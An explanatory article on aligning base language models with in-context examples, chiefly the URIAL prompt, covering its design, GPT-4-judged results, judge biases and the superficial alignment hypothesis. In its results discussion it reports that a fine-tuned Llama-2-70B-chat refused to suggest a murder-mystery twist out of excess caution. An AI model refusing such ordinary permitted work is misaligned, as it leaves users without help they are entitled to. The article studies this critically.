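# Aligning a base language model with in-context examples, and using the prompted model to select training data

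## What is a base model, and what does it mean to align one with a prompt?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT begin as base models. Their developers then train them further on good answers and on judgements about which answers are better, which changes their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In-context alignment is an attempt to get an assistant without this second stage. The developer leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few example questions, each with a good answer, before the user's question. The best-known version is URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), a fixed prompt of rules and three example answers that Lin, Ravichander and colleagues introduced in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023).

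### Why a base model does not answer

Given some text x, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To produce text, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

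Pretraining adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that this objective is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Take the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Lin and colleagues list four things that base models tend to do with a question. The continuations here are invented to show each one:

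- Repeating the question: "Why is the sky blue? Why is the sky blue?"
- Inventing further questions: "Why is the sea salty? Why do leaves change colour?"
- Adding context: "My daughter asked me this on the way to school and I had no idea what to tell her."
- Answering badly: "Because of the air. The air is blue because the sky is blue."

All four are reasonable continuations of some document. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, notes that web pages often list related questions without answering any of them, so it is reasonable for a model trained on such pages to follow a question with more questions. GPT-3 behaved this way in a sample from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it produced requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old.

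Base models still continue past the end of an answer and write more questions and answers in the same format, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) treats as expected behaviour. But some models in that study wrote out other questions from the benchmark's test set word for word, with the correct answers, which suggests that their training data included the test. A recent base model's good benchmark score may therefore be partly due to memorisation.

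### How fine-tuning makes an assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training, but on instructions paired with good answers. For InstructGPT, the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and trained on about 13,000 prompts. The model learns by imitating these answers and sees no examples of what to avoid.

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number, which lets answers be compared. The InstructGPT team asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and trained a model to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number. The loss for one pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where r is the reward, x the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards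 predict that a person is equally likely to choose either answer, and a gap of 2 predicts about an 88% chance that they choose the higher-scoring one. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which limits how well any such model can predict their choices.

Preference tuning then changes the assistant's weights to make preferred answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. A penalty for moving away from the SFT model limits how far training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO treats β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) as the reward,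 where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref. DPO thus scores an answer by how much more probable it is under one version of a model than under another. One can make the same comparison between a model with a prompt and the same model without it.

### What a prompt changes

In-context learning needs no training step. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for it to complete. They called this few-shot learning, with one-shot for a single example and zero-shot for an instruction alone. If C is the set of examples, x the new case and y the continuation, the model computes p(y | C, x) instead of p(y | x), using the same weights. For example, if a page has three questions that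 were each answered carefully, the text after a fourth question will most likely be a careful answer too.

Prompting with a text also has a different effect from training on it. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic illustrate this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) with the numbers 1 to 63. A model with that list in its context gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a fresh text, though it does continue the counting pattern once a sequence has begun. Fine-tuning shifts the model's predictions about text in general towards the examples, while a prompt leaves the model unchanged and gives it a particular beginning to continue.

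Whether a prompted model counts as aligned depends on the definition. Askell and colleagues call an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and a prompt can clearly move behaviour in that direction. But they doubted that a prompt could make a model fully aligned. A prompted model might seem honest while only imitating its training data, for instance by implying that it can book a flight. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) argues that if a natural-language prompt consistently evokes a capacity, it is reasonable to say that the base model has it. That seems right about capacities, but an assistant also needs to use them dependably, and without the prompt the same model goes back to listing questions about the sea. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model with examples in its context learns a new task or recognises one from its training.

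### Log-probability, loss and perplexity

Researchers can also give a model a finished answer and record the probability it assigns to each token. The product of many probabilities is tiny, so they add the logarithms instead. The loss of an answer is its negative log-probability, usually averaged over the tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that average. Suppose a model splits the answer "Sunlight scatters." into three tokens. The probabilities in this table are made up.

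| Token | Probability after the question alone | −ln | Probability with demonstrations as well | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.125 | 2.079 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| scatters | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| . | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Whole answer | 1/64 | 4.159 | 1/8 | 2.079 |

The demonstrations raise the log-probability of the answer from −4.159 to −2.079. The loss per token falls from 1.386 to 0.693, and this drop of 0.693 measures how much the demonstrations helped the model predict the answer. The perplexity falls from 4 to 2. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Most of the improvement is in the first token, where an answer begins to differ from another question.

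Summed loss grows with length, so a short answer almost always has a lower loss than a long one, and averaging removes only part of the problem. Askell and colleagues preferred log(P(a | q) / P(a)), which compares the probability of answer a after query q with its probability alone, because this tends to work better when answers differ greatly in length. Low loss also does not mean high quality, since the endlessly repeated question about the sky is very easy to predict. Quality can improve even as loss rises. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models got worse on held-out loss after one pass through the training data, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

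### How researchers grade a chat model

Multiple-choice tests are a poor way to distinguish an assistant from a base model. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, Meta's base model LLaMA-13B scores 47.0, and Vicuna-13B, a version of it fine-tuned on conversations, scores 52.1. But the two models behave very differently in use. When asked for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B produced three variants of "increasing the money supply".

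Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, proposed using a strong language model to grade other models' answers. Their MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and roleplay, each with a second turn that builds on the first. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the answer to each turn from 1 to 10, and a model's score is its average over all 160 turns. LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and GPT-4 itself 8.99.

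Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn comparisons when ties were excluded, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, agreement between GPT-4's pairwise verdicts and the experts dropped to 66%, where chance would give 33%. Agreement also depended on the models being compared, ranging from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% when one model was much better. The lower agreement on close pairs matters for in-context alignment, because the main comparison, between a prompted base model and its fine-tuned sibling, is often close.

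The same study found several biases:

- Position bias: judges favour an answer because of where it stands. When the researchers swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept to its verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%.
- Verbosity bias: judges favour length. Padding a list with reworded copies of its own items fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%.
- Self-enhancement bias, or self-preference: judges favour their own output. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, though the data were too few to settle the matter.
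- Weak marking of maths: in 14 of 20 trials GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer, a number that fell to 3 when it first worked out a reference answer of its own.

Later studies, reviewed in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), add a bandwagon effect (siding with a supposed majority) and sensitivity to an answer's sentiment to the list of judge biases. Newer judges may be less biased by length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it audited on MT-Bench, but it used only one rubric and one way of varying length, and it warns against generalising. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias differs between model families. In any case, the original URIAL results rely on GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges.

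MT-Bench scores each answer on its own, so position bias does not arise. Bias toward long, polished answers is a greater concern, since the grading prompt includes depth and level of detail among its criteria. Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 but its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3, which shows how much the style of a model's answers can affect its MT-Bench score. MT-Bench also measures little about safety, which Zheng and colleagues admit they largely neglected.

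### Prompted assistants before URIAL

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic made an assistant by prompting a language model. Two of them wrote a prompt of fourteen fictional conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The team reports that models with this prompt often avoided harmful behaviour even though no conversation showed a refusal. Contractors seemed to prefer the full prompt to a version with only one conversation. The prompt made small models worse at writing code but made the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better at it. The team treated prompting as a baseline, and also trained the prompt's effect into the models' weights, which they called context distillation.

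OpenAI used the prompted base model as a baseline for InstructGPT. Two members of the InstructGPT team each spent an hour looking for the best prefix to put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time, so most of the gap remained even with the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the test somewhat favored InstructGPT, because its questions came from people who were writing for InstructGPT models.

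Han got much better results in 2023 with a better base model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, and demonstrations chosen separately for each question. The demonstrations came from a pool of 9,716 OpenAssistant prompts, each paired with an answer by GPT-3.5. For each test question, a retrieval program found the most similar prompts and placed them in the context with their answers, the closest match last, up to 3,000 tokens, which fit 9.4 demonstrations on average. GPT-4 then compared Llama-2's answers to 300 test questions with those of text-davinci-003, an earlier instruction-following model from OpenAI. Llama-2 won 11.4% of the comparisons without demonstrations and 78.4% with them. Meta's fine-tuned Llama-2-chat of the same size won 84.1%.

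The prompted model also had a slightly higher win rate than Guanaco-13B, which was fine-tuned on about 9,000 OpenAssistant examples and won 76.9%. This comparison favours the prompted model because Guanaco is built on the older Llama-1. When Han tried in-context alignment on Llama-1, whose shorter context fit only 3.2 demonstrations on average, the win rate was 36.7%. The prompted Llama-2 also didn't behave well reliably. When asked to insult the user with swearing, it sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

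Llama-2 still reached 62.9% with demonstrations picked at random from the pool. Han concludes that demonstrations should suit the question, and the 15-point loss from picking at random supports that. But Llama-2 kept 51.5 of the 67 points gained, so most of the benefit came from having some well-written answers in the prompt, whatever their topic. If so, a fixed set, which URIAL uses, might do nearly as well as a retrieved one.

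It is unclear whether prompting aligns the model or mainly gives its answers the style that a GPT-4 judge rewards. Longer conversations, hostile requests and direct comparison with fine-tuning can help distinguish the two. A prompted base model takes almost no work to set up, and it can grade answers, assign losses to possible training examples and write answers of its own. Whether any of these signals is good enough to train on is uncertain, because a model that has learned little more than style from its demonstrations would pass on little else.

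## How is the URIAL prompt built, and what did its authors find?

The URIAL prompt is 671 words long, about a seventh as long as the one Askell and colleagues wrote. Lin and colleagues present it as ordinary in-context learning plus a system prompt (general instructions placed before the conversation) and example answers rewritten in a style close to ChatGPT's.

### The system text and the markers

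The system text has eight sentences. In the first two, Lin and colleagues describe the document as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant and explain where the queries and answers appear. This gives the base model a document to continue. In the next four, they describe the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, and ask for safe answers that are well structured, detailed and engaging. In the last two, they forbid content ranging from fake to illegal, "even if it may be helpful", and allow the assistant to refuse controversial topics.

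Lin and colleagues adapted this text from Meta's system prompt for Llama-2-chat. Meta also asks the model there to explain what is wrong with a question that makes no sense, and not to share false information when it doesn't know the answer. Lin and colleagues dropped both requests, though their list of forbidden content includes "fake". They added the sentences about structure, detail and an engaging tone, which matter for the grading.

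Below the system text, each question appears under the heading "Query" and each answer under the heading "Answer". Each entry opens and closes with a fence of three backquotes. After the last example, a program adds the user's question in the same format, then an "Answer" heading and an opening fence, and the model continues from there. If the model follows the pattern, it writes an answer and closes the fence. The program cuts the text at the closing fence, which removes any further questions the base model invents, as it tends to do.

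### Three restyled answers

Lin and colleagues noticed that people often disliked the answers a base model gave after plain examples, even when the facts were right. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote answers that were better structured, more engaging and more polite. They also used lists often, presumably because their reward models had learned that people like them. So each answer in the URIAL examples begins by restating the question in a friendly way. It then gives numbered points where they suit the question, each with a topic, a colon and some details, and ends with a short, conversational summary. Lin and colleagues also included words such as "Hello" and "Remember", which they had identified as typical products of fine-tuning by comparing base and fine-tuned models.

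One example question asks for common types of renewable energy. A plain answer would list only solar, wind, hydropower, geothermal and biomass. The restyled answer lists the same five in the same order, but it also greets the user, includes two or three sentences on how most of them work, adds a paragraph on their shared promise and invites more questions. The word "restyled" is slightly misleading, because the new answer also contains much more information. Some of that information is overstated, such as the claim that solar panels make electricity without any damage to the environment.

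In another example, the user asks the assistant to play a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The answer first stresses the law, then lists six techniques, from building rapport to staying silent. It ends with a reminder that intimidation is illegal and an offer of further help. The example covers role-play, advice and a topic that needs some care.

The remaining question, which comes first in the prompt, asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole the user's money. Lin and colleagues wanted the answer to do more than apologize. It expresses sympathy, declines, and suggests talking to someone the user trusts or reporting the theft to the authorities. It then warns that violence can have serious consequences for both sides. The answer has no numbered list, but it keeps the friendly tone and ends with "I hope it helps!"

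Lin and colleagues got their published results with the original prompt. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), where most of them worked, now recommends two later versions of about the same length, a safer one and one with no refusal. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reprints the outline of the safer version, which has two ordinary examples, then the refusal, then another ordinary example.

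### What the prompt costs

Lin and colleagues write K for the number of examples. The K = 1 prompt keeps only the renewable-energy question and takes 543 tokens. The standard prompt, with K = 3, takes 1,011. For K = 8 they added one example each for mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety, which brings the total to 2,026. The system text takes only about 150 tokens, so the examples make up most of each prompt. Each example after the first adds a little over 200 tokens.

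The URIAL prompt adds about a thousand tokens to every question, but a server can avoid most of the extra work. At every layer, a transformer (the type of neural network behind these models) computes two lists of numbers for each token, called its keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. In these models, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so those for a fixed prefix are the same whatever question follows. The server computes them once, stores them in a key-value cache, and loads them for each new user. For a 30-token question, the model then processes 30 new tokens before it begins its answer, instead of 1,041. The stored keys and values still take up memory, and the model still uses them at each step.

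Retrieving different examples for each question rules this out, because it changes the text near the start of the prompt, and with it the keys and values of every later token. The server has to search for the examples and then recompute the whole prefix each time. URIAL would therefore have a practical advantage even if retrieval gave equally good answers.

### The just-eval-instruct test

To test the prompt, Lin and colleagues assembled just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 instructions from existing collections. The 800 that test helpfulness include all 80 MT-Bench questions and about 420 instructions from AlpacaEval, a popular set for comparing assistants. Lin and colleagues first removed near-duplicates from AlpacaEval, such as requests for recipes for different dishes. About 300 more come from the test set of LIMA, a study of fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. The other 200 instructions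 are harmful requests from two safety collections.

GPT-4 graded each answer to the first 800 instructions from 1 to 5 on five aspects: helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT graded the answers to the other 200 on a sixth, safety. Both models had to give a short reason with every score, and human annotators approved 94.1% of a sample of GPT-4's reasons. Separate scores can show weaknesses that a single grade would hide. For example, when asked whether Facebook had changed its company name, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the fine-tuned version of the base model Mistral-7B, answered that it had not, and GPT-4 gave this answer 5 for clarity and 1 for factuality.

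GPT-4 had no reference answers, however, so its factuality score could reflect only the errors it recognised by itself. It also gave all five scores in one reply, so a good impression on one aspect could more easily raise the other scores.

Every model used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Only the base models also had a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared and helps to stop the model from repeating itself. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that the URIAL results reflect both the prompt and a small change to the decoding. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports that the quality of a base model's answers, with or without URIAL, is sensitive to decoding settings.

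Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with three simpler ways of prompting Llama-2-7B. The first used only the markers. The second added three fixed examples with plain answers. The third followed Han's approach and retrieved the three examples most similar to each question from a pool of 800,000.

### The results of 2023

The table gives the published average over all six aspects, followed by the average of the five published scores other than safety. The last column gives the mean answer length.

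| Model and method | Six aspects | Without safety | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, markers only | 2.90 | 3.16 | 162 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain examples | 3.18 | 3.42 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B, retrieved examples | 3.72 | 4.03 | 157 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.34 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (fine-tuned) | 4.47 | 4.36 | 247 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.63 | 4.58 | 186 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (fine-tuned) | 4.44 | 4.38 | 155 |
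| Llama-2-70B, URIAL | 4.74 | 4.69 | 171 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat (fine-tuned) | 4.67 | 4.60 | 258 |

Plain examples helped little. They cut the average answer from 162 words to 87 and left the depth score almost unchanged, at 2.67 against 2.69, probably because the model copied their short, plain style. URIAL uses the same imitation to get longer and friendlier answers.

URIAL scores 0.61 higher than retrieved examples on the full average, but more than half of that lead comes from the safety score, where its prompt benefits from a system text and a worked refusal. On the other five aspects, the lead is about 0.3. Lin and colleagues also retrieved only three examples, while Han's version fit more than nine into the context on average, so they may not have tested retrieval at its best. Still, three fixed examples on unrelated topics did better than three chosen to match the question, which supports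 the earlier suspicion that relevance matters less than having good answers in the prompt.

URIAL nearly matched fine-tuned models when used with the weakest base model and outperformed them with the two stronger ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a well-pretrained model may matter less for alignment than people had believed, at least for the kinds of questions they tested.

Lin and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning can harm a model. Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly identified Meta as Facebook's new name, but the fine-tuned version got this wrong. Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, on the grounds that such stories might cause distress, while the prompted base model produced ten. These are single cases, and the refusal may be partly due to the system prompt. The researchers gave each fine-tuned model the prompt its developers suggested, and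 they acknowledge that such prompts can make a model prioritize safety. Better evidence comes from earlier work they cite, in which fine-tuning the base model Llama-13B on one set of machine-written instructions lowered its MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3.

The number and choice of examples made little difference to the average scores. Llama-2-70B scored 4.62 with a single example. Going from three examples to eight raised Llama-2-7B's average only from 4.33 to 4.37, with a higher safety score and slightly lower scores on everything else, so Lin and colleagues recommend three. Mistral-7B scored 4.64 with a second set of three examples, compared with 4.63 with the first. They take this as a sign that URIAL is robust to the choice of examples, which seems right for the examples' topics. But the two sets produced answers of almost exactly the same length and the same engagement score of 4.74, which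 suggests that both sets had much the same style. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how examples in a different style would perform.

### How far to trust the scores

Lin and colleagues wrote both the prompt and the test, and the two overlap considerably. In the system text, they tell the model to give well-structured, detailed and engaging answers. Their scoring instructions to GPT-4 define clarity by how well structured an answer is and depth by how detailed it is, and they list engagement as a separate aspect. Three of the six scores therefore measure qualities that the prompt specifies almost by name and that all its examples display. The overlap isn't underhand, since users do tend to like such answers, but Mistral AI and Meta did not train their models with these particular criteria in mind.

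In the murder-mystery example, the prompted Llama-2-70B greeted the user, gave ten numbered twists and closed with an offer of more help. The last five twists repeat the same sentence, except that the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4, the judge, praised the ten ideas as unique and gave the answer 5 out of 5 on every aspect, including depth. A human editor would probably have been less impressed. The example was meant to show the harm done by excessive caution, and it does, but it also shows that a well-structured answer can get top marks even when its content is fairly thin.

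Length is a less convincing explanation for URIAL's lead. Llama-2-70B-chat's answers were about 50% longer than the prompted base model's but still scored lower. With eight examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B's answers averaged 161 words, close to the fine-tuned version's 155, and still scored higher.

Human judgments partly supported GPT-4's. Lin and colleagues report 87.8% agreement between people's pairwise comparisons and the GPT-based ones. In a sample of 100 questions, people preferred Mistral-7B with URIAL in 20.0% of cases and the fine-tuned version in 8.9%. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 16.5% and 8.4%. The other 71% to 75% were ties, so each lead is only about ten questions. High agreement is also easier to reach when most pairs look equal to everyone.

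The test also separates strong models poorly. Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 4.74, compared with 4.75 for ChatGPT and 4.80 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On MT-Bench, by AI2's own figures, the same prompted model scores 7.11 and GPT-4 scores 8.99. Since the test shows almost none of that gap, a difference of 0.07 between a prompted model and its fine-tuned version is little evidence of how the two compare.

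AI2 also published direct comparisons on AlpacaEval's questions, where a judge picks the better answer on each aspect. These are closer, and the pattern across aspects is telling:

| URIAL against the fine-tuned version | Depth: win / loss | Engagement: win / loss | Factuality: win / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.6% / 37.8% | 35.9% / 32.4% | 12.3% / 14.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 48.3% / 41.0% | 42.9% / 33.0% | 15.8% / 17.6% |
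| Llama-2-70B | 48.2% / 36.3% | 36.0% / 24.6% | 9.4% / 9.4% |

URIAL wins on depth and engagement with all three base models. On factuality, it ties once and narrowly loses twice. This is roughly what we would expect if the prompt mainly improves presentation.

An independent team, Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), repeated the test a year later in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*. They used a stricter judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and left out safety because every method scored near the maximum on it. Mistral-7B scored 3.56 with URIAL, a full point below its 2023 average on the same five aspects, and the fine-tuned version scored 3.66. Llama-2-70B scored 3.97 with URIAL and 4.07 when fine-tuned. URIAL had scored higher than fine-tuning on both models in the original test, but now scored slightly lower on both. The new judge is probably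 not the only reason, as Singla and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models a basic prompt, but the original ranking was not very secure if such changes could reverse it.

They also tested the URIAL prompt on models that were already fine-tuned, which comes close to isolating the effect of style. Llama-2-70B-chat gained 0.49 on engagement and lost 0.04 on helpfulness, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 0.56 on engagement and lost 0.26 on helpfulness. Both models' average scores rose. These models could already answer questions and had little to learn from three examples, so most of the rise seems to come from the friendly manner.

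Singla and colleagues were promoting their own method, in which GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the example answers and the system prompt until it rates the results as good enough. With this prompt the base Mistral-7B scored 4.06, well above its fine-tuned version, so the URIAL prompt could be improved considerably. The same worry applies more strongly here, because one version of GPT-4 Turbo revised the prompt and another graded the answers.

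Later tests support the finding that URIAL is far better than no examples much more strongly than the claim that it beats fine-tuning. In Singla and colleagues' tests, URIAL raised the base Mistral-7B's score from 2.10 to 3.56. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) found the same order in Basque, using models adapted to that language. The base model scored 2.98 alone and 3.99 with URIAL, and the instruction-tuned model scored 4.57.

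### Limits, and a use in pretraining

Lin and colleagues do not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for fine-tuning, which they expect may still be needed for coding, mathematics and interactive agents (systems that act through tools over many steps). In their results, the open models, including those with URIAL, were weaker than OpenAI's on coding, mathematics and science. This is a substantial exception because much of the work on assistants now goes into these tasks.

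The program can support longer conversations by appending each finished exchange to the prompt as if it were another example. Lin and colleagues show one in which Llama-2-7B gives a recipe for a Bloody Mary and then answers follow-up questions. Its replies stay on topic, but the second and fourth include another greeting, as the examples do. When asked to name the improved drink, the model gives ten numbered suggestions, seven of which contain "Bloody Mary".

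The proposed use of URIAL most relevant to training is tracking a model's progress during pretraining. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during pretraining. To learn how good an assistant each checkpoint could become, they would normally have to fine-tune it, which takes time and makes the result depend on the fine-tuning data and settings. With URIAL, they could give each checkpoint the same prefix and questions and compare the scores. Any change would then come from pretraining, apart from noise in the judge. For the same reason, Lin and colleagues suggest URIAL as a fair way to compare base models from different developers.

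The second suggestion has had some use. AI2's *URIAL-Bench* is a leaderboard that scores base models on MT-Bench using the URIAL prompt. Scores in AI2's published list range from 3.41 for its own OLMo-7B to 7.11 for Llama-2-70B. The models listed are all finished ones, and AI2 stopped adding more around the spring of 2024. There appears to be no published case of a developer using URIAL to compare checkpoints during a pretraining run, though companies may well do this without reporting it.

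*BOSE*, a 2025 paper that proposes a different way to evaluate base models, points out that models early in pretraining cannot yet answer questions in the required form, which makes their scores unstable. URIAL might help with the form, but a checkpoint too weak to follow three examples would still get a low score that reveals little about what it has learned.

It is also uncertain whether a base model with a better URIAL score becomes a better assistant after fine-tuning. The 2023 results give slight reason to doubt it, because Mistral-7B scored 0.30 higher than Llama-2-7B with URIAL, but Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.03 lower than Llama-2-7B-chat. Lin and colleagues could fairly reply that this supports their argument, since the two companies fine-tuned their models differently, which makes the finished assistants a poor guide to the base models. To settle the question, someone would have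 to give several base models the same fine-tuning and check whether their URIAL scores had predicted how the resulting assistants ranked.

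## Why might a few examples be enough?

Three example answers cannot teach a model much about the world, so when a base model with the URIAL prompt explains something that none of the examples mention, its facts must come from pretraining. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a broader claim about alignment, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, while alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, a small set of examples should be enough because a base model can already write like a textbook, a forum thread or a patient expert, and tuning mainly teaches it which one to imitate.

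Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-65B on 1,000 examples. They selected 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks and wrote the other 200 themselves. The questions varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. People compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new questions. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer its answers to those of a LLaMA-65B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In smaller tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, using more varied questions and better answers in the training data raised the model's score, while adding more similar examples did little.

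LIMA is indirect evidence. It shows that 1,000 good examples can produce answers people like, but this could also happen if a model picks up new skills quickly. LIMA's training set had about 750,000 tokens, and the model trained on it five to ten times. URIAL's prompt has about a thousand tokens and changes no weights, so its success is harder to attribute to new learning.

### Comparing the two models token by token

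Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence before they designed URIAL. Their token-shift test compares a fine-tuned model with its own base model in three steps:

1. The fine-tuned model answers a question with greedy decoding.
2. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the question and all the earlier tokens of the answer, and ranks every token in its vocabulary by probability.
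3. The researchers look up the rank of the token that the fine-tuned model chose. They call the position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is lower.

Researchers ran 1,000 questions through Llama-2-7B and its chat version. The base model ranked the token chosen by the chat version first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The other 7.8% of positions count as shifted. In a comparison of three pairs of base and tuned models of this size, the shifted share was 5% to 7%. The tuned models in two of those pairs had only had supervised fine-tuning.

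The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or organise the answer, such as "Thank", "Here", "However" and the first piece of "Remember", and words used to refuse, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its weight and length.

The two models also differed less as the answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the average rank of the chosen token fell below 5, and towards the end of long answers the base model gave that token a probability close to 1. Lin and colleagues see this as further support for the hypothesis. But the difference would probably shrink somewhat between any two competent models, because a long passage of friendly, numbered advice leaves little doubt about what sort of text comes next.

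### What the test leaves open

An answer can match the base model's first choices at most positions and still be one that the model would almost never write. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens. At the rate for Llama-2-7B, about 16 of them are shifted. If the base model gave each of those 16 a probability of 5% and every other token a probability of 100%, its probability of writing the whole answer would be 0.05¹⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹.

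This calculation is too strict in one respect, because the base model doesn't need to produce that exact answer. Even the fine-tuned model, if it sampled at random and gave each of the 200 tokens an 80% chance, would repeat the answer with a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The base model only needs to reach an equally good answer in its own words. The token-shift test can't show whether it would, because at every step the test gives it the fine-tuned model's earlier words instead of its own. A base model that continues well after "Thank you for asking! The" might never have started a helpful answer by itself.

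Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, focus on what a model can produce with a realistic number of samples, which they call its accessible support. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so it is rarely informative to say that a base model "could" have written an answer. If a good answer depends only on the right opening word, and that word has a 5% chance, 60 samples will include it with about 95% probability. If a good answer needs many unlikely choices in a row, sampling won't find it. Li and Liu call it elicitation when training makes behaviour within the accessible support more common, and creation when training adds new behaviour to that support.

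Elicitation can still change behaviour a great deal. When training maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the ideal probability of each answer is its probability under the base model multiplied by e^(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. An answer that starts out a thousand times less likely than another becomes the more likely one once its reward is higher by more than β ln 1000, or about 6.9β. The switch can look sudden even though the base model could already write both answers. Li and Liu's paper is a position paper, and experiments are needed to determine which case applies to a given assistant.

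### Can the base model write the same answers?

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett tested directly whether Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with the right prompt, could write answers like those of their fine-tuned versions. They used 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth, and 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA collection. For each question, they drew five answers from the prompted base model and compared them with an answer from the fine-tuned model.

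Their measure, Jaccard similarity, reduces each answer to its set of distinct word stems and divides the number of stems the two answers share by the number that appear in either. "Drink water and rest" and "Rest and drink tea" share three of five stems, which gives 0.6. Two answers from the same fine-tuned model are far from identical by this measure. Llama-2-7B-chat's answers averaged 0.34 similarity to one another on the open-ended questions and 0.36 on the disputed ones. Lake and colleagues used these figures as the target.

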